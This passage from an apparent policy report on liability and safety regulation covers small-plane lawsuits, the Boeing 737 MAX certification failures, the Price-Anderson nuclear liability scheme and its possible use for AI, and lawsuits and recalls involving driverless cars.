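Regulation is only part of the reason flying became safer. Jet engines fail far less often than piston engines, and jets fly above most bad weather. Radar, flight simulators and devices that warn of high ground or other aircraft also helped. Often the industry developed the equipment and the FAA then made it compulsory, much as NHTSA did with cars. Airlines also have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which scare away customers, destroy expensive planes and bring lawsuits. These causes are hard to separate because most of the world flies the same aircraft under similar rules, so there is no unregulated group for comparison.

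### Small planes and the 1994 Act

Small private aircraft come under the FAA and the NTSB, as airliners do, and their designs also need type certificates, but their safety record is much worse. They have about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, while American airlines fly some 18 million hours a year and in most recent years have had one fatal accident or none. Much of the gap comes from how the aircraft are flown. A private pilot often flies alone, without an airline's training, dispatchers or spare equipment, and certifying the aircraft does little to change that.

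Small planes also produced much heavier litigation. Owners keep them for decades, so in the 1980s a maker could face a lawsuit over a plane it had sold in the 1940s. The manufacturer Beech studied 203 crashes of its aircraft between 1983 and 1986. The NTSB had blamed none of them on a defect in design or manufacture, but Beech said every one had led to a claim against it, and that defending them cost $530,000 on average. These were a defendant's own figures, and the NTSB's opinion on cause doesn't bind a jury. Still, makers' insurance costs rose steeply. Cessna stopped building piston-engined planes in 1986, and American shipments of small aircraft fell from about 17,800 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994.

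Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which bars most lawsuits against the maker of a small plane once the plane is 18 years old. The limit does not apply if the maker hid a danger from the FAA or if the victim was on the ground. Replacing a part starts a new 18-year period for that part. Cessna resumed building piston planes, and industry shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000, less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. Recession, fuel prices and a large stock of durable used planes had probably hurt sales as much as lawsuits had.

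In 2012, the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the 18-year limit to test whether lawsuits had made flying safer. They found that a plane's chance of an accident fell once it passed the limit. They attributed this to owners and pilots taking more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the maker. This is evidence against relying on makers' liability when the user controls most of the risk. It is weaker evidence about new designs, because a maker is still liable for the first 18 years.

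Federal approval does not otherwise protect a maker. In 2016 a federal appeals court let a widow sue over a Cessna's engine, ruling that a type certificate does not pre-empt a claim that the design was defective. Suing the FAA is much harder. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) that crash victims could not claim damages for how the agency chose to check a design.

### How Boeing's own staff certified the 737 MAX

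Boeing first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2011, to compete with a fuel-efficient new Airbus, it decided to put larger engines on the old aircraft instead of designing a new one. The FAA therefore amended the existing type certificate, which let parts that had not changed much meet older rules. Airlines also wanted their 737 pilots to move to the new version, the MAX, without training in a simulator. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required simulator training.

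The new engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It acted when a sensor on the side of the aircraft measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

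The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its checking, since it could never afford enough engineers. It used to choose these people individually, and they reported to it. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company selects and manages its own unit of approvers. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, overseen by about 45 FAA staff. According to the Inspector General, the FAA at first let Boeing handle 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans, which divide up the work of showing that a design meets the rules. By late 2016 the total had grown to 91 plans, and the FAA had handed over 79 of them.

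### What the FAA did not know

Boeing had classed an MCAS failure as no worse than "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in extreme manoeuvres, so the rules did not forbid reliance on one sensor. That rating depended on pilots recognising and correcting the fault within about four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA.

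MCAS originally moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing changed it to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, work at low speed too, and act repeatedly. Boeing did not send the FAA's safety engineers an updated assessment. The Inspector General found that Boeing had failed to report "the scope and potential safety impacts" of the changes, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, had persuaded the FAA group that sets pilot training to leave MCAS out of its report. He learned of the low-speed change in November 2016 and did not correct what he had told the group. Most airline pilots had never heard of MCAS when the plane entered service in 2017.

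But some of the FAA's flight-test staff had seen the stronger version, and the information did not reach the engineers who judged its safety.

### Two crashes and a grounding

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought it. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots to use an existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer but did not mention MCAS. In December, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

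Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two 737 MAX crashes to 346. Its pilots had cut the power to the tail, as the checklist instructed, but at that speed they could not turn the tail back by hand. China grounded the MAX the next day and Europe the day after that. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world's major regulators.

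The grounding lasted 20 months. The new software compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots now have to train in a simulator. A directive required airlines to make these changes before any MAX carried passengers again. The FAA had the power to do all of this after the first crash.

### Capture, lack of staff or concealment

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) drew on about 600,000 pages of records and blamed Boeing's engineers, its managers and the FAA. It attributed the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture". Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed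 the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules were flawed.

In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General's office, which had criticised NHTSA over GM's ignition switch, agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But it found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's approval unit was not independent enough, and that the engineers who oversaw the unit struggled to balance oversight with their certification work.

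Concealment best explains how MCAS won approval. Even with twice the staff, the FAA would have been reviewing an assessment that described the wrong software. Boeing also withheld the fact that a light meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing found this out in 2017, but DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the congressmen who led the House inquiry, wrote that it did not tell the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

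Delegation made the concealment easy. The FAA had delegated the work that would have led its own engineers to ask how far the tail could move, and the Boeing employees who did it depended on the company for pay and promotion. The FAA delegated partly because it was short of staff, but in October 2018, after years of lobbying by manufacturers, Congress passed a law that pushed it to delegate more. The Lion Air plane crashed 24 days after the President signed the law. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cable from engine debris.

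Regulatory capture, or something close to it, better explains the FAA's conduct in the months between the crashes. By then the agency knew what MCAS did and had estimated the danger itself, but it accepted Boeing's view that pilots could manage until the new software was ready.

### Reforms since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Makers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's command, and must keep it informed of changes. The FAA must review new or unusual safety-critical features itself before it delegates work on them, and must approve the people a maker appoints to the maker's own approval unit. The Act makes it illegal for the maker to interfere with those people. Two of the Inspector General's 14 recommendations remain open, including one to update the rule that let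 the MAX qualify as a version of an old design.

The FAA took over the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air because Boeing's factory had left out the bolts. Nobody died. The FAA capped production at 38 planes a month and later raised the limit to 42. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its workers, and said the FAA had failed to correct problems it had seen repeatedly. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final inspections.

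### The criminal and civil cases

The government charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. It agreed the same day to drop the case after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, and improved its compliance. Prosecutors charged Forkner separately, and a Texas jury acquitted him in 2022. In May 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken its agreement. The company then offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal in December 2024, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In a new agreement with the department in May 2025, Boeing promised $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and the judge dismissed the charge that November.

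Many of the families objected. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against them in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The trial judge had found that prosecutors broke the law by failing to consult the families about the 2021 agreement, but the appeals court held that the challenge was moot because Boeing's own breach had ended that agreement. It also said it had no power to review the dismissal on its merits. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had turned them away in 2023 for coming too early. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

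Boeing has settled nearly all the families' civil suits on confidential terms. Three suits, all from the Ethiopian crash, have reached a verdict. Juries in Chicago awarded $28.45 million to Shikha Garg's family in November 2025 and $49.5 million to Samya Stumo's in May 2026 (Yamat, 2026, *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died*). In August 2026 another jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, an engineer with the UN's food agency (AFP, 2026, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*). Boeing had accepted liability, so the juries decided only how much to award and did not have to judge what it had hidden from the FAA.

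The government's two compensation funds total $944.5 million, an average of about $2.7 million for each person killed. Payments from the second fund, which gives every estate an equal share, began in September 2026, according to Ryan (2026) in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. Some commercial claims remain, including a dispute between Boeing and the aircraft lessor Timaero that a Seattle jury is due to hear in March 2027, according to ch-aviation's *Boeing vs Timaero B737 MAX dispute heads to trial in 2027*.

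## Nuclear power: licensing in exchange for a cap on liability

The families of the 737 MAX victims could sue Boeing for all their losses, even though the FAA had approved the aircraft. Companies also need a federal licence to build or run a nuclear reactor, but a 1957 law limits what the industry must pay if a reactor releases radiation. In exchange, the industry must keep money available for victims, who do not have to prove carelessness after a severe release.

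### One commission to promote reactors and license them

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. In 1954 Congress let private companies into the industry and told the AEC to encourage nuclear power, protect the public from its dangers, and keep making bombs. The country had no urgent need for the electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) explains that officials mostly feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would get ahead in nuclear power.

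A utility needed a construction permit to start building and an operating licence before it could load fuel. The designs were too new for general standards, so the AEC's staff judged each application separately. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviewed each one. The AEC could issue the construction permit while safety questions were still open, expecting the utility to answer them during construction.

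In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee found too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the committee's report and approved the permit by three votes to one. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

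The AEC's handling of emergency cooling did more damage to its reputation. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, a backup system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested this on a model core nine inches long, and about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the original break. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the AEC had little other evidence, partly because it had moved money from safety research to breeder reactors. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that supervised it. When the results became public, some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared the critics' doubts.

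By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote and regulate it. The 1973 oil embargo had also made Congress want an agency for energy research. President Gerald Ford signed the law abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 October 1974, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975, and the research went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The FAA remained responsible for both promoting and regulating aviation for another two decades.

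### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s a licence was not enough to persuade companies to build reactors. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry. But in March 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, working for the AEC, estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. They thought such an accident extremely unlikely. General Electric still told Congress it would stop work on a half-built plant in Illinois unless the government did something about liability.

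Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that summer. Each operator had to buy all the insurance it could get, the government promised up to $500 million more, and nobody in the industry could owe more than the combined $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million "rather arbitrarily", Walker writes, because he did not want to give the industry a blank cheque. The total was 8 per cent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. Anderson also used the bill to fix what had gone wrong in Detroit. It required the AEC to publish its advisory committee's reports on applications and hold a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked both changes but accepted them to get the insurance.

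In 1966 Congress made it easier for victims to claim compensation. After a severe release of radiation, companies must give up most of their legal defences, so a victim has to prove the injury, the size of the loss and that the radiation caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The operator's cover also extends to everyone else who might be liable, such as the reactor's designer, so the victim needs to claim only from the operator.

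In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the NRC, describe the change. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance will pay, every large reactor in the country owes a share of the rest, up to a limit. The government's part disappeared for large reactors in 1982, when the NRC licensed the eightieth:

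| Year | Plant's own insurance | Shared among reactors | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | none | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | none | $560 million |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.0 billion | none | $15.5 billion |

The shared layer now consists of about $158 million from each of 95 reactors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a 5 per cent surcharge could raise the total to about $16.3 billion. No reactor has to pay more than $24.7 million a year, so victims might wait more than six years for the full sum. If the money ran out, Congress would decide whether to pay more. Residents can't insure themselves against a shortfall, because every American property policy excludes nuclear accidents. In 2024 Congress extended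 the scheme for new reactors to the end of 2065.

Reactors below 100 megawatts, which include some of the small designs that companies now want to build, are outside the shared layer. Their limit is still $560 million, and the government pays whatever part of that their insurance does not. That sum in 1957 was worth about $5 billion in 2019 dollars.

### What the pool does to an operator's incentives

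Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor does $10 billion of harm. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion, paying $100 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident pays 1 per cent of the harm, the same share as a company that did nothing wrong. By Shavell's reasoning, the fear of paying victims should therefore have little effect on how much it spends on safety.

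The operator has other reasons to be careful. It would lose its reactor in an accident, and the NRC can shut the reactor down long before one happens. Its competitors also have a stake in its behaviour, since they would pay 94 of the 95 shares. In 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and grades them privately.

The pool may also be too small. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' own estimates of the damage their worst accidents would do outside the plant, which run from about $6 billion to $57 billion. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors melted down, did more than $200 billion of damage. Critics call the cap a subsidy, and economists disagree about the subsidy's size. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, and the Congressional Budget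 Office at about $600,000 in 2008. The difference comes mostly from guesses about how likely a very large accident is, and there have been too few accidents to settle the question.

### Duke Power and Silkwood

In 1973 an environmental group, a union and forty people living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas sued to have the Price-Anderson Act struck down. The trial judge agreed, holding that the $560 million liability limit had no rational connection to the possible damage, that it encouraged carelessness, and that it made a few victims bear the cost of electricity that benefited everyone.

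The U.S. Supreme Court reversed him without a dissent in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that any figure for the cap would be arbitrary, but he thought an accident above the limit was extremely unlikely, and Congress had promised to step in after one. Unlimited liability might also be worth less to victims than a guaranteed fund, because the utility could run out of money early on, which is the judgment-proof problem again. Burger rejected the argument that the cap would encourage carelessness, because licensing remained as strict as before and an accident could bankrupt the utility anyway. To get into court, the residents had had to show that the plants would probably not exist without the cap. Their success helped the government argue that Congress had a good reason for the cap.

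Karen Silkwood's case tested whether a federal licence protected a company from state juries. Silkwood was a laboratory analyst and union activist at Kerr-McGee's plutonium fuel plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974 she found plutonium on her body and in her flat, and days later she died in a car crash on her way to meet a reporter. Her father sued over the contamination, and the jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, although federal investigators had found only one breach of the rules in the incident, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. The Price-Anderson Act did not then cover plutonium plants, so its cap on liability did not apply.

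Kerr-McGee argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so an Oklahoma jury could not punish it for the way it ran the plant. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before that states could not set their own nuclear safety rules, but in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) it held, five to four, that federal law did not bar the punitive award. Justice Byron White found that Congress had passed the Price-Anderson Act on the assumption that victims could still sue under state law. He acknowledged the tension with exclusive federal control of safety, but thought Congress had decided to tolerate it. Silkwood's family settled in 1986 for $1.38 million.

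The decision affects reactors less than it first appeared to. In 1988 Congress gave federal courts jurisdiction over all suits about nuclear accidents and barred punitive damages where the government would have to cover them. Judges disagree about whether that bar also applies when the industry's own money would cover the damages. Several appeals courts have since held that federal radiation limits set the standard of care, so a jury cannot find an operator negligent for staying within them.

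### What Three Mile Island cost

On 28 March 1979 a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes melted about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that the insurers already had money available and advanced living expenses to families who left. Some families later sent back what they had not spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

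About 2,000 residents claimed that radiation had made them ill, and these claims took longer to resolve. A federal judge dismissed them in 1996 for lack of evidence, and the last litigation ended only in 2003. Insurers paid about $71 million in all, of which $42 million went to claims and $29 million, or 41 per cent, to expenses. By comparison, asbestos defendants and their insurers spent 30 per cent of the money on their own legal costs. The pool paid evacuated families within days, but it did not make disputes over illness any cheaper.

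Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers spent on the public's claims. This supports Burger's view that the owner would suffer most from an accident, at least when the containment building holds, as it did in Pennsylvania. The NRC now requires operators to carry $1.06 billion of insurance for the plant itself, separate from the Price-Anderson coverage.

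### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities ordered 31 reactors in 1967. They later cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, and then ordered no more for about thirty years. The industry has often blamed its regulator, and one utility executive compared the permit process to the Spanish Inquisition. The average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970, because the Atomic Energy Commission's caseload had grown by about 600 per cent while its staff had grown by 50 per cent.

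After Three Mile Island the NRC changed many of its rules while dozens of plants were half-built, and companies had to tear out and redo finished work. Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that reactors under construction at the time of the accident typically cost nearly three times as much as earlier ones and took more than twice as long to build. The most extreme case was Shoreham, on Long Island, which its owner finished at a cost of more than $5 billion. The plant never sold any power because the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan that the NRC required for a licence.

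Other evidence supports an economic explanation. General Electric and Westinghouse started the boom by selling the first large plants at fixed prices, and they lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, but that rate fell by more than half after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for a decade. Utilities began cancelling reactors in large numbers years before the Three Mile Island accident, and they cancelled many coal plants too. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in 2020 that more than half the rise in reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 came from items such as supervising labour, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings.

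The best test of whether licensing held the industry back came after 2007, when utilities applied again. The NRC licensed 14 large reactors under a simpler process that combined the construction and operating licences. Only two are running, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and started about seven years late. The owners of two more in South Carolina stopped work in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Most of the others were never started, because natural gas had become cheap. A 2009 rule on aircraft impacts did add to Vogtle's cost by forcing design changes. But the companies that never started building already had licences, so a lack of licences didn't stop them. Economics was probably the main reason utilities stopped ordering reactors, and regulation a good part of the reason the plants they had already started cost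 so much. The liability cap was in force throughout, so it was not enough to keep the industry growing.

### A regulator under orders to hurry

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The next month he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. In July 2026 *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page proposal. The changes described in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) would apply to existing plants as well as new ones.

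In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants rely on test data from reactors that the Energy and War Departments sponsored, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026). Applicants still have to meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their reactor differs from the one tested. Another final rule that month is meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year, and the simplest in six months, Newsroom America reported.

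In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose warning the AEC overrode in Detroit. The committee will now concentrate on new designs and important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman supports the change, and a panel of part-time experts may well do better work on fewer questions. It is too early to know whether faster reviews will miss problems. But Burger upheld the cap partly because licensing was strict. Congress has now extended the cap by forty years while the President presses for quicker licences.

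### Copying the scheme for AI

Several writers want something similar for AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, because one mistake in either could cause a catastrophe. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making developers of the most capable models strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes, up to a limit. Developers would have to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to study the risks and monitor their customers. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government cover harm too large for any insurer and charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of the danger. Developers could lower their fees by making their models safer.

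*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also sees the nuclear schemes as a possible model but expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover to require. Instruments can measure a release of radiation, whereas an AI agent's damage may look like an ordinary software fault or a human attack. Making only the developer liable would also free a careless deployer from liability, though the deployer may have given the agent its instructions and access. And the nuclear pool spreads a loss across 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models.

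Congress capped reactor owners' liability only after requiring them to get a licence for each reactor. This matters for the 2026 dispute over a liability exemption for AI companies, because a cap would be easier to copy than the licensing that came with it.

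## Driverless cars: permits, recalls and a jury verdict

No federal agency licenses driverless cars the way the NRC licenses reactors. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA, the federal car-safety agency, acts when a vehicle violates a standard or proves defective. None of its standards yet specifies how well software must drive. States decide who may drive on their roads, so some now license driverless cars. Injured people can also sue.

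Who is responsible for a crash depends partly on how much of the driving the car was supposed to do. Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its own speed, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's robotaxis, the car does all the driving within certain limits, such as one city, and nobody inside has to be ready to take over.

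### Permits, crash reports and recalls

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one and a third for offering the cars to the public. A separate state commission decides who may carry paying passengers. Arizona required much less. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. The DMV cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber moved its tests to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them.

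NHTSA's strongest power is the recall, which it can use only if it learns of the defect. Under its older reporting rules, carmakers filed figures on deaths and injuries every three months, reported a death only if somebody had blamed the vehicle, and did not have to identify cars with automated systems. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued on 29 June, required companies to report individual crashes involving systems at Level 2 or above. The agency amended the order that August, in 2023 and most recently in 2025.

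The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers any crash where the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A company must report the crash within five days if somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag went off. For the more automated cars, it must also report within five days if a vehicle needed towing, and report most lesser crashes monthly. The deadline runs from when the company first hears of the crash, even if only from an unverified news story or customer complaint. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

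Before 2025 companies had one day to report the worst crashes, and they had to report Level 2 crashes even when the only consequence was a towed vehicle. Some people had expected the new administration to repeal the reporting order, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA defended the longer deadline in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, on the grounds that its staff often did not follow up for several days and most companies phoned them straight after a serious crash anyway. That is a fair reason for allowing five days, but it does not explain why companies must still report tow-away crashes for fully automated cars such as Waymo's and not for Level 2 cars such as Teslas. NHTSA has also found that companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as fully automated ones, and the reverse, which weakens the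 data.

Still, the reports lead to recalls. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose test cars had been in 16 reported crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to stop for slow ones. Avride filed a recall of 223 vehicles on 20 August and was to finish updating their software by the end of that month, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The process took less than four months, and only one of the 16 crashes had caused an injury, which was minor. Few car defects in NHTSA's history have been fixed that fast, partly because a company can repair software without asking owners to visit a garage.

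### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking down, and police found that her phone had been streaming a television programme.

The NTSB, which investigates road accidents as well as air crashes, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. When it identified the danger, with about a second left, a delay that Uber had built in to prevent needless braking postponed the braking. Uber had also switched off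 Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and it had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn.

The legal consequences came in this order:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2018 | Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests |
| By 29 March 2018 | Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on confidential terms |
| March 2019 | A county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime |
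| November 2019 | The NTSB published its findings |
| September 2020 | Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide |
| July 2023 | Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' supervised probation |

The NTSB listed the driver's inattention first among the causes of the crash, and also blamed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Herzberg's family settled before their lawyers had questioned any Uber engineer under oath, and what the public knows about the software comes almost entirely from investigators with no power to punish anyone. The NTSB asked NHTSA to make companies submit safety plans before testing, but NHTSA kept the plans voluntary. It did not order companies to report crashes until more than three years after Herzberg died.

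### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software misjudged where the car had hit her, treated the crash as a minor side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

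Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later reported that staff had meant to show all of it but had connection trouble, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging.

On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, and its chief executive resigned. The penalties for withholding facts took much longer. Cruise paid the passenger commission $112,500 in June 2024. That September it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging, and in November it accepted a $500,000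 criminal fine for a false report. News outlets reported that it settled with the woman for $8 million or more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million, which is trivial to a company of that size. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more. The DMV could withdraw it without proving negligence, finding a defect, or persuading a jury that the Cruise car had worsened the injuries caused by the fleeing driver. The FAA had the same power over the 737 MAX and chose not to ground it after the first crash, so the power alone is not enough. But the DMV had little stake in Cruise's success, and Cruise's concealment came to light within days.

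### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest verdict came from a crash involving a driver-assistance system, not a driverless car. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with his Tesla Model S on Autopilot. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles an hour and overrode Autopilot's 45-mile-an-hour limit for that road. He dropped his phone and bent down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

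McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign, but the judge's pre-trial ruling also described evidence against Tesla (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025)). The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, yet it neither sounded a warning nor braked. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autopilot's steering was only for highways, but its software let drivers switch the feature on anywhere. In three months of ownership, McGee had set off 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut Autopilot off because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded the strikeouts and restarts but did little about them.

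Tesla had good arguments too. McGee accepted that watching the road was his job. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have crashed even without Autopilot, and one of them never claimed that the emergency brakes should have worked.

Benavides's family sued in April 2021, and Angulo the following year. They settled separately with McGee. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla refused to settle for $60 million. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two claims but let the jury decide whether Autopilot's design and warnings were defective. On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.57 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

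The split of fault matters because Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so nobody could reduce their award by blaming them. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. A driver found 67 per cent responsible would collect nothing in most states, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

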